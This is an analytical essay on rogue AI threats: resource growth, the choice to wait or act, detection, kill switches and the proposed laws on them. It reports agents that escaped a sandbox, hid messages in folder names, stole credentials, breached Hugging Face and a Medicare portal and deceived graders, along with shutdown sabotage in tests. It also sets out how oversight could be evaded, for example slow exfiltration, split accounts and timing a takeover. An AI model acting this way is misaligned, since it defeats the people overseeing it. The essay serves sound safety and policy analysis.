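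One real case covers a single step of the loop. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that ROME, an experimental agent from a lab associated with Alibaba, diverted chips meant for its own training to mining cryptocurrency without being told to. A firewall flagged the activity. The researchers attributed it to a side effect of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards an AI for good decisions. A growing AI would need to turn money into chips, and ROME did the reverse, but the case shows that an agent can stumble on such an exchange without planning it.

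Many users will give their AI agents access to money, so those agents will not need to steal it. The UK AI Security Institute classified more than 1,000 finance tools for AI agents and found that new tools increasingly let agents make transfers and trades, while earlier ones mostly let them read data.

### People and robots

The simplest way for a rogue AI to get human help is to pay people, most of whom would never need to know who employs them. Karnofsky also lists deception, blackmail and promises of good treatment after a takeover. Helpers could rent servers and buy property for the AI. The authorities might find this property hard to spot or seize because it would officially belong to a human.

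AI systems can persuade people, and larger models are better at it. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, conversations with AI changed people's views on political issues, and training a small model specifically for persuasion could make it as persuasive as much larger ones. Getting someone to commit treason is much harder than changing their opinion. Emotional attachment may matter more, because people who are attached to an AI might oppose switching it off even if nobody bribed them. A third of 2,028 people in a UK survey had used AI for emotional support or company within a year. When one companion service broke down, posts in its online forum rose to more than 30 times the usual rate, and many users described symptoms of withdrawal.

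People who knowingly help a rogue AI are also a risk to it. If each of 100 helpers independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them does is only 37%. Unwitting helpers are safer, but the AI can only give them tasks that look innocent.

Robots would reduce the need for helpers. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might get people to manufacture many robots with hidden means of control, but this would be slow. Most industrial robots are arms fixed to a factory floor, so an AI that took over a car plant could use them to weld car bodies but not to repair a power line.

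Copying takes minutes or hours once a machine is available, earning money takes days or months, and building factories takes years. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a struggle with a superintelligent rogue AI might be long because power takes time to build up. Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that, as of October 2026, AI agents had broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but full escape remained hypothetical.

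### What an AI still needs from people

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself. Its chips need grid electricity, which depends on people to run the power plants and make spare parts. The chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, spread across the world. Engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads, having learned it through apprenticeship.

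The group says the AI could perhaps learn to do all this itself, but it would have to practise to be confident, and people would notice an AI running a chip factory far more easily than an AI lying about its goals. Capable robot hands would not be enough, since most humans have excellent hands and cannot make a chip. The AI could instead force or persuade the necessary people to work for it, but there are many of them in many countries, and it could not choose only those who are easiest to persuade.

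One reader objected that the argument overlooks obvious partial solutions because it never considers the problem from the AI's side. The objection has some merit. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100-equivalents is about 1.1 kilowatts each, so eight of them use as much power as seven average American homes. A large solar installation with batteries could supply that. If unused chips keep well, a store of 100 run ten at a time might last 50 to 70 years. An AI running on so few chips could therefore outlast the grid by decades, provided that somebody or something replaced the batteries and cleaned the panels. It would then have to rebuild industry from almost nothing.

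An AI with long-term goals would be unlikely to try to kill everyone early on, because it would still depend on people. This dependence offers less protection against an AI that wants to rule people and have them keep its infrastructure running. It offers none against an AI that does not care about surviving, as AI Impacts accepts.

Automation makes AI less dependent on people each year, and people do most of the automating because it is profitable. If robots maintain power lines and AI systems run chip factories, the AI learns to do this work openly, as part of its assigned tasks. People also come to rely more on AI. Gruetzemacher describes a "slow capture" over years, in which human skills decline and oversight weakens without any attack. In the resource ratio, the AI's side (A) rises because it needs fewer people, and humanity's side (H) falls because people can do less without AI.

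### The objection that it would wait

If an AI's position improves every year, it has good reason to hide until the odds suit it, as titotal's critics on LessWrong argued. Spelled out, the objection has five premises:

1. An AI clever enough to threaten humanity knows that a failed attempt would probably end in its shutdown.
2. It can hide its aims in the meantime.
3. Waiting strengthens it, as people give AI more resources and responsibilities.
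4. It will still be running, with the same aims, when its chance comes.
5. It can recognise that chance.

Humans will never face a rogue AI while they have the upper hand. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid hopeless attacks on the government and wait for a chance to rise together.

Premise 4 is the weakest. Developers replace their models often, and an AI that expects this may have to gamble. Gruetzemacher adds that the replacement may be better aligned with human wishes, in which case the older AI cannot count on its successor to finish the job. How far this matters depends on the numbers. Let p₀ be an AI's chance of success now, p₁ its chance after t months, and q the monthly risk that people replace or discover it. If it cares only about succeeding, waiting is better when

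(1 − q)ᵗ × p₁ > p₀

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success if it acts now (p₀) and a 90% chance if it acts in two years. If its chance of being replaced (q) is 5% a month, it has a 29% chance of lasting two years, so waiting gives it a 26% chance of success and is the better choice. If q is 10%, waiting gives it only about a 7% chance, so it should act now. The two options are equal when q is about 8.7%. Frequent replacement can therefore push an AI to act early, but that helps people only if p₀ is low, and in this example one early attempt in ten succeeds.

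An AI could also copy itself out of its developer's control and wait elsewhere. This would let it avoid being replaced, but it would have to take a risky step early, during the self-exfiltration window.

Premises 2 and 5 require skill that early systems may lack. ROME set off a firewall, and OpenAI's agents left traces at Hugging Face, neither of which looks like patient strategy. The UK AI Security Institute also searched more than 2,700 records of its tests for models that deliberately hid their abilities and found none, though its monitors might have missed subtle cases. All this evidence has a selection effect, because an AI that was waiting successfully would not appear in it. An AI's mistakes also help only if people act on them, and Karnofsky expects scattered incidents that do not stop anyone from using AI.

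The objection also assumes that AI systems keep one another's secrets. A rival with different goals might attack first, or report the plot in return for better treatment. If 100 independent systems each had a 1% chance of revealing itself in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. But copies of a single model are not independent, because they tend to reason alike, so they may all wait or all make the same mistake. Karnofsky assumes that AI systems would coordinate against people, and if they did, competition between AI companies would offer little protection.

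Given the replies, some rogue AIs will probably act too early, but others may wait, and those may be more dangerous.

### The ratio in the three situations

Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers it studied used about 6.1 million of them. These figures give a rough idea of how humanity's lead in total chips could vary.

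| Situation | AI's chips | Everyone else's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Confined, a small hidden group of agents | 1,000 (assumed) | 16,000 to 1 |
| Confined, every chip OpenAI uses | 1.74 million | 8 to 1 |
| Spread, Palisade's simulated upper limit | 13,000 (one per copy) | 1,200 to 1 |
| Entrenched, every chip the five developers use | 6.1 million | 1.6 to 1 |

Even a ratio of 8 to 1 understates humanity's advantage over a confined AI. Such an AI has little money, few helpers and no other computers to run on, and it loses access to all its chips as soon as its developer acts.

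The 1,200 to 1 ratio for an AI that has spread overstates the human advantage, because most of the chips on the human side aren't used to find its copies. The growth formula is a better guide than the total in this case. The AI must pay for or steal every new machine, and the ratio improves if defenders remove copies faster than the AI adds them and worsens if they remove them more slowly.

An entrenched AI has the resources of the people who rely on it. The 1.6 to 1 ratio assumes the extreme case in which all the leading systems turn on people together, but even a single developer's share of computing power is growing. If OpenAI's computing power quadruples in 2026 while the world's triples, as Epoch AI's projections suggest, the lead over OpenAI falls from 8 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Many of the remaining chips run services that people would need during the conflict, and the engineers who could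 keep those services running by hand may have retired.

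## Could a rogue AI be detected while it is still weak?

How much early detection helps depends on how fast the rogue AI is growing. If its resources double every T days, a delay of t days multiplies them by

2^(t/T)

If the AI's resources double every week, a ten-week delay in detection multiplies them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the defenders' usable resources stay the same, a lead of 1,000 to 1 shrinks to about 1 to 1. The danger comes from long delays, since a single day adds only about 10% to the AI's resources.

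Growth may also be much slower. The second and third rows of the table use the earlier example of copies that each earn $1,000 a day and cost $15,000 to set up.

| How the AI grows | Resources after ten weeks, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Doubles every week | 1,024 times |
| Reinvests its earnings, no losses | 92 times |
| Reinvests its earnings, defenders remove 5% of copies a day | 3.2 times |
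| Adds its starting amount again each week | 11 times |
| Waits without growing | the same |

Even fast growth slows when an AI runs out of machines it can reach. An AI that starts with 1,000 chips, doubles them weekly and can reach only 50,000 will have them all in under six weeks. If defenders find it in week ten instead of week six, it will have no more chips, though it may have used the month to make people depend on it.

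### Where the signs would appear

The developer's logs are the best place to look for signs of a rogue AI, because a confined AI can only act through its developer's machines. Logs can record the commands an AI runs, the accounts it creates and its chain of thought, the text in which many models reason before they act.

Network traffic could reveal an escape. Sending a terabyte of model weights at the full speed of a one-gigabit connection would exceed a simple limit on outgoing data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists volume checks among the company's new defences. An AI could try to stay under the limit by sending the weights more slowly, but at 1% of full speed the transfer would take nine days, during which somebody might notice it.

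Outside the developer's machines, cloud companies and banks would have to do much of the monitoring. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, 1,000 chips cost $72,000 a day, and someone has to pay for them. But an AI that split the rental among 100 accounts would look like 100 ordinary customers spending $720 each.

Unexplained power use would expose only a large operation. At 1.1 kilowatts per chip, 1,000 chips draw about 1.1 megawatts, which is easy to miss in a data centre that uses 100 megawatts. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would draw about 110 megawatts, more than that whole data centre. If the AI took over chips that were already busy, power use might not change.

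A rogue AI becomes easier to detect as it makes more copies of itself. Suppose it starts with one copy outside its developer's control, the number of copies doubles every week, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being noticed on any given day. The chance that somebody has noticed at least one copy reaches 50% after about six weeks, when there are about 70 copies. If the daily chance of noticing each copy were ten times higher, this would happen after about three weeks, when there are about eight copies. Finding one copy would give people a reason to search for the others, though it wouldn't reveal where they are.

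### The Hugging Face breach

People at OpenAI saw the first signs of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face more than six weeks before it happened. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit software flaws, on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and on an unreleased research model trained to be persistent. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere.

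The agents escaped the sandbox through Artifactory, which supplied it with software packages. In May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

| Date | Sign | OpenAI's response | Timing |
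|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet | Testing continued | 46 days before the breach |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced the cause and decided not to stop the test | 14 days before |
| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of the overloaded Artifactory service | Staff rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July | 6 days before |
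| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory's access rights | Staff stopped the tests | 8 days after it began |

Despite the repair in early July, agents were back on the internet by 8 July and had rebuilt their message board by writing messages into folder names. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's systems disclose secrets when they opened it. Agents then went from running code in one part of those systems to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

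Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The AI system it uses to sort through its security data connected the separate warning signs, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it still did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

After OpenAI's security tool raised the alarm on 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. The two companies compared their findings and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

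OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That day would have been valuable because about 12,700 of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions, or 72%, took place on or after 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

The claim is plausible, because these models wrote openly in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the test's automatic graders. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring after studying this incident, so the system's ability to catch the same attack in hindsight is weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

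An earlier alarm would also have been useless if staff had responded as they did on 27 June, when they understood that agents were using Artifactory to move through the network but let the test continue. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause any activity that triggers a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff would have stopped the test two weeks before the breach.

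### Deciding how serious a warning is

Staff are more likely to misjudge an alarm if nobody has agreed in advance what it would mean. Intelligence agencies deal with this problem by listing the signs of a threat beforehand and tracking which ones appear. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply the method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They propose seven indicators:

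- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals while appearing to be aligned with human wishes
- manipulating people, especially vulnerable ones
- deception
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission
- goal misgeneralisation, when an AI learns a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere
- drift, when an AI's behaviour gradually gets worse during use

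Their scale has five warning levels above a baseline of zero.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators anywhere |
| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
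| 5, emergency | Controls and corrective measures fail, and harm occurs on a large scale |

The paper does not assign a current level, and the Hugging Face breach shows how hard it would be to choose one. The breach began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. But the agents took resources without permission and tried to deceive the graders, and two such indicators in one system point to Level 3. The damage to another company's systems could support Level 4. The scale would need a rule for tests that affect the outside world before anyone used it to trigger a response.

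The scale also measures observed misconduct rather than an AI's strength, so the level would not change if an AI gathered 100,000 chips without anyone noticing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues themselves warn that by Level 4 the AI systems may already be widely used, and that an AI may act faster than people can respond. The levels therefore seem more useful for deciding how much to prepare than for ordering an emergency stop.

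### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government learned of it only because OpenAI eventually sent an email. The agent was researching medical spending in an internal test. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one agency and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. There it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

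According to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past agent runs. It took another 29 days to email the agency responsible, Services Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

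The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

Services Australia detected nothing itself, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's inquiry will also examine why. Hugging Face caught its intruder within days, although the agents there performed thousands of actions, which gave it far more to notice.

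Neither group of agents was trying to multiply. If the Medicare agent's resources had doubled every week, they would have grown 210-fold by 12 August and another 18-fold by the time OpenAI sent its email.

### Duties to report

A duty to report can only shorten the delay after somebody notices. In the Medicare case, it could have removed most of the 29-day wait and the 18-fold growth that might have happened during it, but none of the 54 days before anyone noticed. It could also have sent the report to someone who would read it promptly.

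The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the European rules may not cover the model that carried out most of that breach, which OpenAI never released. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition of an incident centres on physical harm and on models that deceive their developers, so the Medicare breach probably would not have counted.

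A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a similar gap. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report any incident that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, any loss of control, and any case in which a model sabotages a shutdown order or conceals its abilities or actions from monitors. The requirement would apply only to events outside structured testing. Both of OpenAI's breaches began in tests, so the company might not have had to report either.

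The Australian government planned to introduce its own bill by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, said reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place. OpenAI has set up a voluntary system for publishing cases of misconduct by its models, and cases that affect outsiders go on its "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Delaying publication can make sense while a software flaw is unfixed, but the flaw doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim.

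To help against a growing AI, a reporting rule would have to cover any unauthorised access to outside systems, including access that began in a test or hurt no one. The deadline would also have to be short, because an AI that doubles every week grows more than fourfold in 15 days but only about 10% in 24 hours.

### Models that suspect a test

Developers also test models for dangerous behaviour before release. These tests are less informative when a model recognises them, because it may behave well only during the test. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

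A model that suspects it is being tested does not always act differently. Anthropic's researchers therefore looked inside its models for signs that suspicion had influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such signs in 43% of test records for the recent model Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures do not measure whether the models behaved better or worse as a result.

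Models seem less likely to suspect a test during ordinary work. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models, which voiced suspicion in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test but in only 5% to 24% of the real-use sessions studied from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models can often tell a test from real work. A rogue AI could use that ability to choose when to act.

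Watching real work avoids part of this problem, but monitors miss some misconduct even in tests, so AISI treats its counts of cheating attempts as lower bounds. Developers can also set traps, such as false passwords that no honest agent would use. If one in ten exposed passwords is a trap and the AI cannot tell which, it has only a 12% chance of using 20 passwords without setting off an alarm. Traps also make waiting riskier for the AI, since it cannot be sure that an apparent opportunity is real.

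### How much detection could add

Detection gives people information and time. It does not take chips away from an AI, so it helps only if people can then stop or remove what they have found. If an AI doubles its chips every week, detecting it ten weeks earlier could make humanity's advantage in chips 1,000 times larger. If the AI waits without growing, early detection does not improve the ratio of chips, but it does take away the AI's chance to choose when to act.

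Monitoring software can raise an alarm within minutes. People have been far slower to act on alarms and pass them on, and the two OpenAI cases suggest that speeding up these steps would save the most time.

The usefulness of detection depends even more on the AI's situation. Detection is most useful against a confined AI, because the developer mainly lacks information. Once an AI has spread, many of its copies may run on machines whose owners don't monitor them. An entrenched AI is easy to locate, but its misconduct may be hard to distinguish from the many things people have asked it to do, and people may be reluctant to believe a warning about a service they need.

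Looking for a rogue AI is also less of a burden while it is still on its developer's systems than after it has spread. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000. Staff would have 100 false alarms a day to check, which would take 50 hours at 30 minutes each. A large AI company can easily afford that. Searching for an AI that has spread could mean inspecting the payments and cloud accounts of millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

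## Can a kill switch stop an AI that resists?

A kill switch is a technical means, prepared in advance, of slowing, suspending or shutting down an AI system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that there is no red button for doing this. Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so operators can't stop one by pulling a single plug, but they can intervene at several levels.

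| What the operator stops | What ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| A request | One action or answer | The agent, which can try again |
| An agent | One running copy and its task | Other copies, and any notes or files it left for them |
| An account's credentials | Everything that relies on that login | Copies with other logins, including stolen ones |
| A model | Every copy the developer runs | Copies on other people's machines |
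| The servers | Every program on those machines | Copies on other servers |

Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs, and MuleSoft promises that this works even if the agent tries to evade it. But an operator can only block credentials it knows about and controls. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face with other people's credentials, which OpenAI could not cancel.

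Small interventions disrupt little work but may leave the cause of the problem in place. OpenAI's repairs in early July wiped the agents' message board, but the agents soon had a new one. After the breach, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. This was far more thorough, but it delayed a lot of legitimate research.

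Most of these switches are software, which is another problem if the AI resists. By 19 July the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters, and an AI with that much access might be able to cancel an order to stop.

Having several switches helps only if they don't share a weakness. If three switches each have a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 attempts. But if one administrator password controls all three, an AI that steals it can disable them together. Cutting the power to a server room by hand doesn't require that password, but it also stops everything else in the room.

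### Tests of models that resist shutdown

Palisade Research has run the best-known tests of whether models resist being switched off. In 2025 its researchers gave models a series of basic maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the machine would shut down if the model asked for another problem. The researchers counted how often the model interfered with the shutdown script and carried on.

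Three OpenAI models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction to allow the shutdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Latest OpenAI models ‘sabotaged a shutdown mechanism’ despite commands to the contrary*. Codex-mini succeeded in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Palisade Research later tested more models and found rates as high as 97% in some set-ups.

Critics objected that the instructions conflicted, because the models had to finish the problems and also accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, told models in a similar test that the shutdown took priority, and the resistance disappeared. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had been confused about what people wanted and were not trying to preserve themselves.

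Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance* describes the group's attempts to remove the conflict between finishing a task and allowing a shutdown. One version of the instructions asked the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". Another made the shutdown an explicit exception to the instruction to finish. Clearer wording reduced resistance, but some models still interfered with the shutdown.

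The critics are probably right that the tests don't demonstrate a desire to survive. But an operator still has a problem if a model disables a switch to finish its maths. If 100 independent copies each had a 7% chance of resisting, the operator could expect about seven to resist, and the chance that none would is less than 0.1%.

But clearer instructions would not protect against an AI that had gone rogue. The models in these tests could also access the script that was supposed to stop them. The results are a good reason to put the switch where the AI can't reach it. They don't show how often a model could defeat a switch like that, and the 2025 rates may not apply to current models.

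### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Even a switch that works is useless until somebody uses it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company now decides when to stop its own models:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
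3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of picking up suspicious activity.
4. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Under this rule, staff no longer have to prove that an AI is dangerous before they stop it. They stop it if they are still unsure when the half hour ends.

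The two half-hours add up to an hour between the first sign and the decision to pause. In that hour, an AI's resources would grow by only 0.4% if they doubled every week, but 2.2-fold if they doubled every 53 minutes, Palisade's simulated upper limit. At that rate, they would have grown 75-fold in the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the tests in July.

The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also covers all tool use by the stronger Astra models. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

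OpenAI's stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would take people out of the most urgent decisions (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). According to The Next Web (2026), the company told two House Democrats on 2 September that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities.

Such a procedure would work like a circuit-breaker, an automatic stop that trips at a set threshold and is easy to reset. The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the extra damage an AI would do while people checked it, and C the cost of an unnecessary stop. Stopping immediately is better when

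p × L > (1 − p) × C

or, equivalently, when p is greater than C/(C + L). If an unnecessary stop costs $50,000 in lost research and a delay could cause $10 million in damage, the system should stop for any alarm with more than a 0.5% chance of being real. If the same AI also runs hospital services, and stopping it by mistake would cause $10 million in harm, the threshold rises to 50%. Automatic shutdown is therefore much easier to justify for internal tests than for an entrenched AI.

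An automatic switch also depends on its monitor detecting the attack. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 against 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time, so an automatic switch connected to it would never have tripped for half of the attacks. Anthropic designed these attacks specially, so the figures don't measure the miss rate for ordinary misconduct, but a rogue AI that knew it was being watched would also choose its methods carefully.

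### The AI Kill Switch Act

OpenAI can change or abandon its procedure at any time. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want the law to require the ability to shut down powerful AI. They introduced their bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has two main tests for coverage. First, developing the AI system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At $3 per chip-hour, $100 million would rent 10,000 chips for about four and a half months. Second, the company must offer the system to others, for example as a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

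Companies that meet both tests would have to be able to stop running the model, cut off all or selected users, and shut the system down completely. They would have to report large-scale harm, sabotage of a shutdown, concealment from monitors and loss of control, and these incidents could also lead to a government order. The bill defines loss of control as the AI pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

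This definition of loss of control is much broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Under it, a single agent changing its own safety restrictions without permission could count as a loss of control, even if staff corrected it within minutes.

The secretary of homeland security would decide whether an incident had occurred, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate. The bill asks the department to consider increasingly severe measures: slowing the AI or reducing its computing power, disabling an ability, suspending the system, and shutting it down. Another option is to move essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI.

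The company would carry out the order itself. The news agency Anadolu reports that the department would get no direct access to the company's servers. The company would have to act "as soon as practicable" and confirm that it had done so. Officials could then inspect its systems. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the appeal.

Breaking the general rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. The smallest company covered would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the maximum fine for defying an order would equal about two weeks of that revenue for each day. A company that earned $20 billion a year from its model would make $20 million in about nine hours.

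These powers are better suited to a reluctant company than to a fast AI. A company has 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long if the AI is doubling every week. Officials could act sooner if they learned of the incident another way, but they would still have to consult each other and contact the company. The order would be most useful if managers knew their model was dangerous and kept it running for the money.

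The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January, after which its sponsors would have to introduce it again. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which proposals could become law.

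### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The bill probably would not have applied to the test in which the agents reached another company's systems, because it makes an exception for "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, as taking place in a controlled environment. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being controlled once the agents reached the other company's systems. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exception still applied.

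Coverage would be another obstacle, because an unreleased research model did most of the damage, and OpenAI neither offered it to customers nor earned $500 million from it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and its agents copied some private data into a public dataset. Read literally, the revenue test would exclude even a released model in its first calendar year, because the model would have earned nothing the year before. The department could close this gap in its required annual update of the definitions.

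The testing exception is harder to fix. Developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it, and they would test less if the government issued an order every time they succeeded. As with reporting, the rule could cover any behaviour that affects outside systems and exempt the rest.

Even full coverage would have made little difference in July. OpenAI could stop its agents and was willing to do so once it understood what was happening. But by then it had missed or misjudged several warnings, and a legal duty to have an off switch would not have corrected those mistakes.

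### Two other bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a simpler requirement in the AI Emergency Button Act. Any advanced model sold in the United States would need a kill switch, and the company, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could add delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September.

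The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, to write standards for finding AI agents on an organisation's network, checking who built them, monitoring them and cutting off their access. Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of the Act's sponsors, compares this to giving every agent a driver's licence, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026).

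Accounts differ on when the bill was introduced. Sabin's *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (2026) reported the plan on 3 September. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* says the bill was introduced on 15 September, but on 16 September WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it as not formally introduced.

| Bill | Who could stop the AI | Where it would help most | Progress |
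|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer, if necessary on a government order | On the developer's own service | In a House committee since July |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | On the developer's own service | Paul blocked fast passage in the Senate; House version introduced in September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | The organisation whose network the agent uses | On networks outside the developer's control | Introduced in the House in September |

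Of the three, only the Stop Rogue AI Act would do much about an AI that had already spread. Its guidelines would not force anyone to search, and an AI could avoid organisations that followed them. But the AI would have fewer places to hide as more networks became able to recognise unauthorised agents.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could apply to models before their release. WLRN reports that it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". The European Commission has been able to order a general-purpose model off the EU market since 2 August 2026, The Next Web reports, but such an order would not stop the model from running elsewhere.

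### When the US government forced a withdrawal

The US government has already made a company withdraw AI models, and it did so without a kill switch law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let users find and exploit software flaws.

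The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the controls lasted from 12 June to 30 June and that users regained access on 1 July.

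The government therefore removed two leading models from public use for almost three weeks. This is encouraging evidence that the authorities can make a company withdraw a popular service. The dates do not show how many hours passed between the order and the cutoff, a delay that would matter most against a fast-growing AI.

The withdrawal also affected far more people than the order required. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so a partial restriction became a complete one. A graduated response works only if the company has already built the controls it needs. An order to disable one dangerous ability could also become a complete restriction if the developer had no way to switch that ability off separately.

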